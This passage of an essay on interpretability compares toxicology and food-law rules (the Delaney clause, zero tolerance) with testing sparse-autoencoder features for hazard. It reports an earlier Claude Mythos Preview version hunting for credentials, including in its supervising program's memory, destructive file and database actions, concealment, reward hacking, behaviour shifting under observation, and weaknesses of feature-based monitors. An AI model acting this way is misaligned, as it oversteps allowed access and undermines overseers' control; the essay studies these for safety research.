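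Attribution can also fail outright, because it assumes that leverage stays constant as the feature's activation falls to zero. Suppose a feature widens the score gap by one point per unit of activation up to 3, and has no further effect above that. At an activation of 8, its leverage and attribution are both zero, yet ablating it would narrow the gap by three points.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, extended the method from single words to whole behaviours. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (briefly training it further) on narrow bad examples makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. Their model had learned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by how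 much more they contributed to the misaligned answer. The top 100 contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activation had risen most. The same was true for a second fault, in which a model inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs.

### Steering Claude Mythos Preview

Steering tests capability more directly. Some of the most informative results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April 2026. The researchers worked with earlier versions of the model, starting from harmful acts those versions had committed, mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

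In one session the model had to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but it lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to read them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed the tools for reading memory, so both its label and its activation gave obvious reason to suspect it.

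Lowering the feature reduced the credential search, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Raising it moderately also reduced the search, but in those runs the model often flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue, well before the steering was strong enough to garble its output. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the harmful act more common, and a larger one made it less common because the model refused.

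Anthropic suggests that such features carry both the idea of a forbidden act and a negative connotation, so that a small amount of the feature makes the idea more prominent and a large amount triggers refusal. In support of this, the ten emotion directions closest to the unsafe-code feature were all unpleasant and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Their cosine similarity to the feature was only about 0.13, a small overlap, though more than chance would produce in a space of thousands of dimensions.

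A separate experiment studied destructive acts, such as deleting files the user had not mentioned or altering a live database in response to a question. The researchers cut real transcripts just before the act, then steered the model as it continued from there many times. Besides SAE features, they used emotion vectors, which they obtained by comparing the model's activity on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Persona vectors came from similar comparisons between personalities. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had developed the emotion vectors for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

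| What the researchers raised | Deliberation before acting | Destructive acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | less | more |
| Unpleasant emotions ("frustration", "paranoia") | more | fewer |
| Careful personas ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | more | fewer |

Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern. Pleasant emotion vectors were more active before a destructive act than before a harmless pause for thought, and the other two kinds were less active. Anthropic's interpretation is that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones make it stop and think. Someone sorting directions by label would have rated "peaceful" among the least likely to be hazardous.

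Calm is not dangerous in general, and it seems to protect against reward hacking, which means cheating on the way a task is scored. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated more when they steered it away from calm or towards desperation. The models differ, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but this result suggests that a direction can be hazardous for one behaviour and protective for another.

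The system card also reports that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when researchers lowered three directions connected with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently under observation. Cooperation with human misuse increased most, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Steering with control directions, taken from innocuous pairs of sentences such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller or insignificant effects. Even with the test-related directions lowered, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. The increase in misaligned behaviour matters for hazard tests because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

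The published curve for the unsafe-code feature covers only one transcript, and the card describes random controls only for the test-awareness experiment. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The team found no clear correlation between a feature's causal effect and how much its activation shifted over that stage. An assessment of a feature in one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

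### Dose and response

Toxicologists rarely settle for testing one dose. They plot the size or frequency of an effect against the dose, and in the simplest case the curve starts near zero, steepens and then levels off. A common formula for it is the Hill equation:

$$E(d) = E_{\max}\,\frac{d^{\,n}}{d^{\,n} + D_{50}^{\,n}}$$

Here $d$ is the dose, $E_{\max}$ the largest effect that any dose produces, $D_{50}$ the dose that produces half that effect, and $n$ the steepness of the curve. Pharmacologists call a substance potent if $D_{50}$ is low and efficacious if $E_{\max}$ is high, and one does not imply the other.

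Features could differ in the same way. Suppose feature A has a $D_{50}$ of 0.1 and can cause harmful answers at most 10% of the time, while feature B has a $D_{50}$ of 0.4 and a maximum of 60%, with $n = 4$ for both. At a steering strength of 0.1, A produces harmful answers 5% of the time and B about 0.2%. At 0.4, A produces them about 10% of the time and B about 30%. A researcher who tested only one strength could rank either feature as more hazardous, depending on the strength chosen.

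*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) applies these ideas to language models and warns against summarising a steering effect as a single slope. The slope depends on the steering strength at which researchers measure it, and it becomes meaningless when the effect is near its ceiling. Comparing the steering strengths needed to produce the same effect can still work there.

The Hill curve can only rise, so it cannot describe a feature whose effect reverses. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a reversal could occur under Anthropic's account of the unsafe-code feature.

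| Steering strength | Model considers the harmful act | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |

Testing this feature only at strengths 0 and 3 would make it look protective, but at strength 1 it more than doubles the rate of harm. Poisons can behave somewhat like this. For example, large doses of copper salts can trigger vomiting, which limits how much the body absorbs.

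Besides reversing, the effect of steering can change with strength in other odd ways. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three patterns across five traits. Steering towards autonomy or deference grew more effective as its strength increased, until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse and high ones produced a different, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed what the model normally did. Neither the length of the steering vector nor the depth of the layer predicted which pattern would appear. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that steering towards them had the opposite effect.

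The comparison with toxicology is weakest on units. A milligram per kilogram of body weight means the same in every laboratory, but Templeton and colleagues measured steering in multiples of a feature's highest observed activation, while Anthropic measured it as a fraction of the average size of the model's internal activity. Extrapolating from large doses to small ones is also riskier for features. Toxicologists often give animals far more of a substance than any person would eat, assuming that smaller doses do less of the same harm. That assumption would fail for a feature like the one in the table, where weak and strong steering have opposite effects.

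### Persona features and other harmless labels

Hazardous features are hardest to find by reading labels when their labels sound innocent. The best evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, each on bad advice in a single field. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions.

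To find out what had changed, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They compared average activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. After filtering the results, they identified ten features. Raising any of them made the original model misaligned, and lowering them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

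The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and several others concerned sarcasm. But three were labelled "understatement", "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", and a reviewer searching the dictionary for dangerous features would probably have passed over them. A shortlist of the 200 features whose activation rose most would have missed six of the ten.

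Once steering had shown that the toxic persona feature mattered, its activation became a useful signal. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the team's tests found no misalignment. The tests first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing later found a feature that looked even less suspicious. It had the highest attribution for both emergent misalignment and endorsing users' mistaken beliefs, and steering with it produced each fault more strongly than steering with any other feature tested. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments about policy and governance. The words it promoted in the output, including "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", were a better clue. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

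Features with bland labels can also protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell furthest responds to instructional, explanatory writing. Raising its activation brought misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model the researchers tried. Features for sad news and for answers in question-and-answer text also helped. But lowering many of these features in the well-behaved model had little effect, so a test that started only from such a model could have missed them.

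More recent work on open models suggests that labels are somewhat useful for finding hazardous features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security, and shortlisted the 200 features per training subject whose activation rose most. They then picked 126 features across the four models, mainly for suspicious labels such as jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. Of these, 25 (20%) each made an aligned model misaligned when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning that model.

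The team also steered with 50 randomly chosen features per model from the same shortlists. In the three models for which they give averages, the highest misalignment rate averaged between 2.2% and 4.6% for the selected features and 0.2% or less for the random ones. Features with suspicious labels were therefore much more likely to be hazardous, even though four out of five were false alarms. The random samples could still have missed hazards, because even if none of 50 sampled features is hazardous, up to about 6% of the pool could be.

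Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the rise in a feature's activation and the feature's effect under steering. A feature's power to cause misalignment also didn't predict its power to suppress misalignment. In a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, raising a feature for "polite uncertainty markers" cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

How easily people can interpret a feature is not much of a guide to how hazardous it is. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how predictable the SAEs' features were from their descriptions with how well they steered the models. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering roughly 65% of the time. The correlation vanished when the researchers kept only the features that most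 affected the model's next word. They measured success at inserting a concept into fluent text, which is not a direct measure of harm.

### A role in a larger mechanism

A feature's hazard depends on what it does once active, but its label usually describes the texts that activate it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) attribute activation to the SAE's encoder and the subsequent effect to its decoder. They compared the decoder's directions with the model's vocabulary and found that only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of words, though the exact share depends on the cut-offs they chose.

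They checked the method by ablation, pairing each word-promoting feature with a control feature of matching size. In each of sixteen sets of trials, removing the word-promoting feature changed the score of its main word more than removing the control did in at least 88% of pairs. Other features may work by changing which earlier parts of a text the next layer draws on. Such a feature could matter a great deal without promoting any recognisable word, and a label based on the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal this effect.

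Knowing the mechanism can explain results that otherwise look arbitrary. In Claude Mythos Preview, deliberation reduces destructive acts and pleasant emotion vectors reduce deliberation, which helps explain the effect of the "peaceful" vector. This mechanism also suggests examining anything else that makes the model deliberate less.

Templeton and colleagues thought that a truly satisfactory analysis of safety-relevant features would involve their circuits, the chains of features that produce a behaviour together. But requiring this before calling a feature hazardous would be too strict, because Lindsey and colleagues could trace only a minority of answers to their satisfaction. Doctors knew that smoking caused lung cancer long before they could explain how, and they were right to act on that knowledge.

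### A minimal hazard test

A feature is hazardous if it has a causal effect on harmful behaviour. Labels, activation and attribution help researchers choose which features to test, and understanding the mechanism helps them generalise from the result.

1. Name at least two harmful behaviours and the situations in which they could occur. A feature that reduces destructive acts may increase cheating.
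2. Collect realistic transcripts, cut them just before the harmful act, and let the model continue many times without steering to establish a baseline.
3. Ablate the feature wherever it is active, to find out whether the model relies on it in these situations.
4. Lower and raise the feature at several strengths, most of them within the range that occurs naturally, and stop where the output becomes incoherent.
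5. Repeat the steering with random features at matching strengths.
6. Record how the behaviour changed as well as how often. A model that refuses and a model that never thinks of the harmful act may have the same score.
7. Run the test on a misaligned version of the model too, since some protective features show their effect only there.

Random controls are essential because steering a model in any direction disturbs it. In a refusal experiment by He and colleagues, raising a randomly chosen feature cut refusals of harmful requests almost to zero. Without another feature for comparison, anyone would have taken that feature for a dangerous one.

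If harm rises clearly above the controls at a strength the feature reaches in ordinary use, the feature is hazardous for that behaviour. If harm rises only at many times the natural maximum, the feature is still technically a hazard, but it matters mainly to someone who can tamper with the model's internals. If harm does not rise, we can conclude only that the test found no hazard for these behaviours in this version of the model. Even with no harmful act in 100 continuations, the true rate could still be about 3%.

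Testing one feature at seven strengths for three behaviours, with 100 continuations for each combination, takes 2,100 continuations, not counting controls or a second version of the model. Testing all 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary this way would take about 25 billion.

### Whether single features are the right unit

One might object that harmful behaviour doesn't come from features one at a time. If two features can each make a model hide an error, ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other still causes the behaviour, so both would pass the test. Feature splitting makes this more likely, since it can spread one hazard over a dozen features that each have a small effect.

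Peiris argues that emotion vectors may also partly track the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left or having a clear path and the tools to follow it. People describe such situations in emotional language, so the two would overlap. This would explain why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a character trait, had the same effect on destructive acts. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in the episodes where Claude Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, which Anthropic had analysed using both SAE features and written summaries of the model's activity. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

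*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* raises a similar doubt. Its subtitle, "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits", implies that five separately named directions largely acted on one underlying tendency. Sometimes the dictionary has no suitable feature. In two training episodes, written summaries of Claude Mythos Preview's activity suggested that it was reasoning about how its work would be graded. The researchers found no SAE feature for this and suspected that their dictionary was too small.

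The objection holds for negative results, because a feature that passes the test alone may still be hazardous in combination, just as residues that are harmless separately can be harmful when eaten together. It is much weaker against positive results. Raising the toxic persona feature by itself was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions, whatever other features were involved.

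To deal with mixtures, regulators group pesticides that act on the body in the same way and assess them together. Researchers could do the same for a language model by ablating or steering a feature together with others that point in similar directions, promote similar words or are usually active at the same time. There are far more possible groups than features, so researchers would have to choose groups based on evidence of a shared effect. OpenAI's ten persona features would be a natural first group, since their directions were more similar to one another than those of random features.

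## Rules that act on any detection

The most direct response to an unstudied finding is to act on it, however small it is. Food lawyers call this *zero tolerance*, a rule that forbids any detectable amount of a substance. The argument for it applies to substances that can cause serious harm and have no known safe dose. If a laboratory detects one in food, people are eating it, and nobody can assure them that the amount is harmless. Any detection therefore calls for action, and the regulator never has to estimate the size of the risk.

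Arthur Flemming, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, made this argument to Congress in 1960 when he testified that nobody could tell the government "how to establish a safe dose of any cancer-producing substance". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes him in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995).

A rule against "any residue" sets no numerical limit, so in practice it forbids whatever amount a laboratory can detect. If a new method lowers the detection limit from one part per million to one part per billion, the rule becomes a thousand times stricter, although nobody has changed its wording or learned anything new about the substance. American regulators and courts spent almost forty years trying to deal with this problem.

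### The Delaney Clause

Congress added the best-known zero-tolerance rule to US food law in 1958. Under the rule, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not treat an additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". It is called the Delaney clause after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led a two-year House investigation of chemicals in food.

The clause was nearly left out of the law. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the FDA opposed it, arguing that its own draft already barred unsafe additives and that there was no reason to single out cancer. The bill the committee reported in late July 1958 did not contain the clause. Delaney persuaded the committee to add it about two weeks later, and the FDA's parent department dropped its objection because a mention of cancer might "allay any lingering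 apprehension". Only one congressman, A. L. Miller, openly opposed the amendment, saying it would be impossible to administer.

The clause applies only after someone has tested a substance and found that it causes cancer. The 1958 law requires manufacturers to show that other additives are safe before using them, unless experts generally recognise them as safe. A trace of an untested chemical could therefore be illegal because there was no evidence that it was safe, rather than because of the clause.

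Detection mattered because the law's definition of an additive covers anything that can reasonably be expected to end up in food, including chemicals that seep out of packaging. *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978) says that up to 10,000 substances might reach food indirectly. It also repeats a newspaper's figures that the smallest detectable amount was 50 parts per million in 1958, and that chemists could detect parts per trillion twenty years later. Packaging materials that chemists had once thought stayed out of food turned out to shed traces into it, and each of them became a potential additive.

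Saccharin went into food at about 400 parts per million. Drinks in one kind of plastic bottle picked up less than ten parts per billion of acrylonitrile, a suspected carcinogen, which is at least 40,000 times less. If a substance was a confirmed carcinogen, the clause treated both amounts the same.

### DES and the meaning of "no residue"

Congress made its first exception in 1962, for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that farmers gave to cattle to promote growth. Scientists believed DES caused cancer in animals, so the FDA could not approve new uses of it in feed. Some manufacturers with approvals from before 1958 kept selling it, which gave them an advantage over newcomers.

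Animals clear DES quickly, so their meat may contain no detectable amount if they stop receiving it early enough before slaughter. Congress therefore added a proviso to the clause, allowing a carcinogen in animal feed if it did not harm the animals and if government-approved methods found "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs.

Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that this made safety depend on the quality of the test. She reminded the House of a hormone that the government had considered safe for chickens, until later tests found residues in the birds' skin. Taking the chickens off the market had cost $10 million. She said new methods kept revealing residues that earlier ones had missed, "but by then the damage is done". She proposed deleting the proviso and lost on a voice vote.

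Manufacturers had the opposite fear, that the FDA would keep looking for finer methods and use them to withdraw existing approvals. Flemming had assured Congress that the department would follow "the rule of reason" and would not change its methods without a scientific need. Sullivan's warning soon came true for DES. By 1976 the FDA was moving to withdraw approval of DES implants because it had found residues that the methods of a decade earlier could not have detected.

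Until 1977 the FDA judged each drug separately and generally required that the best available method find nothing. It then set general criteria, which a court struck down for procedural reasons. The FDA proposed them again in 1979 with a few changes. Merrill reports that the agency rejected the most literal reading of "no residue" as a "Catch-22", because modern chemistry had confirmed that any drug leaves some residue.

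The new criteria based the permitted amount on risk. Suppose animal tests imply that eating a drug at one part per billion of the whole diet, every day for life, adds a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. The FDA regarded that risk as acceptable. It assumed that meat makes up a third of the diet, so meat could contain three parts per billion. The manufacturer then had to supply a test that could reliably measure that amount. Under the version in force by 1995, meat in which a laboratory had measured two parts per billion officially contained "no residue".

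### Bottles, dyes and pesticides in court

The FDA banned acrylonitrile bottles in 1977, after tests showed harm in laboratory animals. The manufacturers had developed a new bottle with so little acrylonitrile left in its wall that a method sensitive to ten parts per billion found none in the liquid inside. The FDA's commissioner banned that bottle too, inferring from older bottles that some acrylonitrile must be getting into the liquid.

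The manufacturers challenged the ban in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. By the time the court decided *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), chemists could detect 0.1 parts per billion, a hundredth of the smallest amount they could detect at the time of the FDA's hearing. The new data supported the commissioner's view of the bottle he had banned. But Monsanto's expert said the data also suggested that in bottles with even less acrylonitrile, the plastic held it so tightly that none escaped. If he was right, the more sensitive test could justify allowing a bottle that the commissioner would have banned by his original reasoning.

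The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the FDA, partly because of the new data and partly because the commissioner seemed to think the law left him no choice. The second law of thermodynamics implies that any two substances in contact will mix to some extent, so if a single molecule were enough to make a substance an additive, everything that touches food would be one. The court held that the FDA needed to find migration "in more than insignificant amounts" and could disregard negligible traces.

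That ruling concerned the definition of an additive. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the same court stopped the FDA from disregarding negligible risks under the Delaney Clause itself. The case concerned two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. For comparison, the court cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mould toxin, every 250 days carries a risk of one in a million.

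The judges agreed that the dyes' risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the FDA could not approve them. Under the clause, a dye found to cause cancer was unsafe, and Congress had rejected more flexible versions. The FDA also argued that a dye with such small risks did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this argument, saying that the FDA was using the small risk to people to deny that the dyes had caused cancer in animals.

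The D.C. Circuit saw that the clause could make people less safe. Because it covered only cancer, a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect. The industry warned that the problem would grow, since scientists had known of four human carcinogens in 1958 and knew of 37 by 1978, plus more than 500 animal carcinogens. Chemists had become able to detect more substances in food, and increased animal testing was identifying more substances as hazardous.

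A dye's legality also depended on whether the regulator tested the whole dye or its ingredients. In 1984 another appeals court had allowed the FDA to approve Green No. 5, which contained traces of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. The D.C. Circuit accepted this distinction between a dye and its impurities. A dye that passed the test could therefore legally contain traces of a carcinogen, but one that failed was illegal however small the risk.

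The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for pesticide residues on raw crops under a law that weighed risks against benefits. Processed food usually needed no separate approval if its residue stayed within the limit for the raw crop. The Delaney Clause applied when processing concentrated the residue above that limit, or when processed food was treated directly. The EPA tried to keep some approvals for carcinogenic pesticides because the risk was negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a third appeals court held that it could not, however small the risk.

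In December 1994 the two agencies asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the FDA's definition of "no residue" was lawful. The Office replied in October 1995 that the FDA could reject a test that was too crude to detect a risky amount, and that it did not have to adopt a more sensitive test just because one existed. But once an approved test detected a residue, the FDA could not call the result "no residue".

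The Office of Legal Counsel noted in a footnote that the FDA might reach much the same practical result by approving a test that detects residue only at or above the risk level. Consumers would eat meat with the same residue, but it would be legal because the test hadn't detected any. This gives both regulators and manufacturers a reason to avoid better tests, though the manufacturers' reason is stronger.

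Meanwhile, the EPA had to apply *Les v. Reilly*. It had proposed revoking 26 approvals for seven pesticides, all under the Delaney Clause. The EPA's *Revocation of Pesticide Food Additive Regulations* (1996) revoked 13 of them under the clause and the other 13 because they had turned out to be unnecessary. Between the proposal and the revocation, the agency had changed how it estimated residues. For crops that processors blend, for example, it now used an average from field trials instead of the highest single value.

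The fungicide mancozeb shows how much could depend on such details. The EPA expected about two parts per million of residue in oat, barley and rye bran alike, twice the limit it now considered right for the grain. People eat oat bran as it is, so use on oats needed an approval, which the clause forbade. Barley and rye bran go into other foods, which dilutes the residue, so use on those crops needed no approval and could continue.

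Later in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The House voted 417 to 0 for a new standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which meant, according to the accompanying report, a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. The law also included an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The clause still applied to food additives, colours and animal drugs, as Turner (1998) pointed out in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, although many newspapers had announced that it was dead.

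### Banned drugs in Europe

A 1990 European regulation banned veterinary drugs if authorities could not establish an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can safely eat every day. One was chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that remained legal as a human medicine. In rare cases it causes aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Hanekamp and Wijnands, in a critical article from about 2004, cite an estimate of roughly one case in 30,000 or more courses of treatment. They add that nobody had documented a case caused by residues in food.

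Since no amount was legal, laboratories worked with the European Union's "minimum required performance limit", the concentration that every official laboratory had to be able to detect and confirm. Officials had set it as a standard for laboratories, without considering toxicity, but it came to serve as the limit for food. After laboratories found chloramphenicol in shrimp from Asia in 2001, the rule became the subject of an international trade dispute. Hanekamp and Wijnands warned that falling detection limits would lead countries to destroy more and more food, and that countries with better laboratories could use the rule to keep out imports.

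A detection was also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than officials had assumed. Animals break down nitrofurans, another banned group of antibiotics, so quickly that laboratories test for what is left afterwards. For one of these drugs, nitrofurazone, they test for semicarbazide. Chemists then found semicarbazide in food from glass jars that had nothing to do with antibiotics. It had formed when heat broke down a foaming agent in the lids' plastic seals. Treating some foods with bleach also produced it. The laboratories had identified semicarbazide correctly but were wrong to infer from it alone that nitrofurazone had been used.

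Hanekamp and Wijnands wanted to replace zero tolerance with a fixed limit of 0.5 parts per billion. Part of their argument relies on the disputed theory that small doses of poisons can be good for people, but the semicarbazide findings don't depend on it. The EU later introduced "reference points for action", fixed concentrations at which authorities must act, so more sensitive instruments alone no longer make the rule stricter.

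### The case for an absolute rule

People defended the Delaney Clause despite its many awkward results. Turner, a consumer lawyer, argues that it solved a problem that more flexible rules had not. Food law used the word "safe" both for the scientific finding that a chemical does no damage and for the political judgement that its benefits justify the damage. The clause separated the two. Scientists were free to use their judgement in deciding whether a substance caused cancer, and Congress had already decided what should follow.

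The FDA's record gives this argument some support. To draw up its first list of about 200 substances "generally recognized as safe", the agency wrote to 900 scientists. Only 350 replied, and 194 of them endorsed the whole list. The FDA dismissed complaints about safrole, a flavouring, and cyclamate, a sweetener, and later had to act against both. Turner also doubts that anyone can measure a one-in-a-million risk or work out the combined effects of many permitted residues, and if that is right, a numerical limit may only look more scientific than a ban.

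An absolute rule is also harder to weaken. A company that wants an exception has to persuade Congress in public instead of an agency in a technical hearing. That can work when the public cares enough. When the FDA proposed banning saccharin in 1977, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. The D.C. Circuit thought Congress had accepted such a rigid rule partly because companies could seek exceptions this way, and partly because of widespread fear of cancer and the belief that people could easily do without a few colours.

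These arguments are strongest when a reliable test has shown that a substance is hazardous and people can give it up without losing much. They are weaker when the likely replacement is worse, or when the ban would cover something people need. Turner's case also depends on the first decision being a reasonably clear scientific question, as it often is when the question is whether a chemical gives rats tumours.

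### Features of high concern

Neither part of the 1958 law would do much about the backlog of unassessed features. If developers had to show that every feature was safe before releasing a model, they couldn't release any models. A Delaney Clause for features would apply only to features already shown to be hazardous. If it banned any model containing such a feature, it would probably ban every capable model, because models also need features such as deception for harmless tasks.

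In the nearest proposal from an AI company, the company would act when a feature activates, not just because the feature exists. In November 2024 Roger Grosse published three sketches of *safety cases* for future models that might be capable of sabotage on an Anthropic blog. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. One sketch relied on interpretability. Researchers would identify "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them. If those features activated more than a handful of times, inside the company or among its customers, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

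The sketch was not company policy. A forum post about it, *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, quotes Grosse admitting that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

The plan resembles the DES proviso, in which Congress allowed a carcinogen in the cow as long as an approved test found none in the meat. Here, a dangerous feature is allowed in the model as long as the monitor rarely finds it active in use. The premise that there is no safe level may be more plausible here than it was for food dyes, since a single successful act of sabotage could do great damage. But the premise that detection shows presence is doubtful, because a feature labelled "intent to carry out a harmful plan" might also activate on a spy thriller or a question about a historical assassination. Like semicarbazide, it could be correctly detected and still have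 an innocent source.

Even a very low rate of false activations would trigger the rule almost at once. If a watched feature activates wrongly in one response out of 10 million, and the model gives 100 million responses a day, there will be ten false alarms a day. If a handful means five, the company would have to withdraw the model within about twelve hours. With 1,000 watched features at the same rate, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day. Keeping the total to five a year would require each feature to activate wrongly in no more than about one response in seven trillion.

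Staff could review each alarm before counting it. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms from one feature would take less than two hours a day, but 1,000 features would need more than 200 people working eight hours every day. If the model formed a harmful plan once in a billion responses, reviewers would see about one real case every ten days, among some 100,000 false alarms. They might have fewer transcripts to read if a single thriller set off fifty features at once, but they would still spend nearly all their time on innocent material.

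False alarms are easier to measure than missed cases. If a feature triggers no alarms in 30 million ordinary responses, its false-alarm rate is probably below one in 10 million, and a developer handling 100 million responses a day could run this test in about seven hours. Measuring missed cases is much harder because it requires examples of a model actually planning harm. A developer under pressure to avoid withdrawals could therefore raise the activation threshold until the alarms stopped and benefit immediately, while any increase in missed cases might stay hidden. The FDA faced a milder version of this temptation when it chose how sensitive a residue test had to be.

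A larger dictionary would also tighten the rule, even if its wording stayed the same. Suppose one live feature in 10,000 is of high concern. Researchers would have to watch about 100 features in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and about 1,200 in the largest. At ten false alarms per feature per day, the daily total would rise from about 1,000 to about 12,000, although the model was the same. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify the dictionary, the features and the activation thresholds, just as the DES proviso relied on approved methods. Someone would then have to decide when a better dictionary justified changing the list.

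All this assumes that researchers can find the right features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how they would do it. An SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training text, so a feature that is almost never active in ordinary use is hard to find with one. Researchers would have to get the feature to activate in another setting and hope that it worked the same way in ordinary use.

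Goldowsky-Dill suggests several ways to do this. Researchers could train the SAE on an earlier version of the model that has had no safety training, or on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. They could also steer the model towards bad behaviour. Telling it to behave badly would probably not be enough, because a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when instructed. He thinks researchers might gather enough evidence to believe that such features carry over to normal use, but would find it hard to be highly confident.

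He expects less difficulty with features that are a problem only in some contexts. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and researchers could use such scenes to find a deception feature. They could then test whether the same feature activates when the model assures a user that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. But a feature that is often active in harmless role-play can't serve as an alarm on its own.

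Someone replying on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and might prove impossible. They suggested that a combination of features could work where a single feature did not. For example, an alarm might go off only if a feature for harmful intent was active and features attributing the thought to a fictional character were not.

Such a condition could remove many false alarms. If fiction caused 99% of them, the 10,000 a day would fall to 100, which a small team could review. But a model that treated a real act of sabotage as part of a story would not set off the alarm. Any rule of this kind also works only if the model cannot carry out the harmful act without activating the watched features. Ablation experiments can show that a feature matters in the cases researchers have tried, but a model might have another way to do the same thing.

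Anthropic has since moved from hypothetical models to real ones, with a pilot report on sabotage risk in the summer of 2025. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the team says that working with current models and learning what interpretability evidence was available "changed our focus quite dramatically".

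## Thresholds below which nothing is examined

Because instruments can detect more substances than anyone can act on, regulators have also tried setting an amount so small that they could leave a substance alone without testing it. Lawyers call this principle *de minimis*, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It is hard to show that a trace is trifling when nobody has studied the substance, so toxicologists look at how potent the substances they have tested are and assume that an untested one is unlikely to be much more potent.

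### How the FDA arrived at half a part per billion

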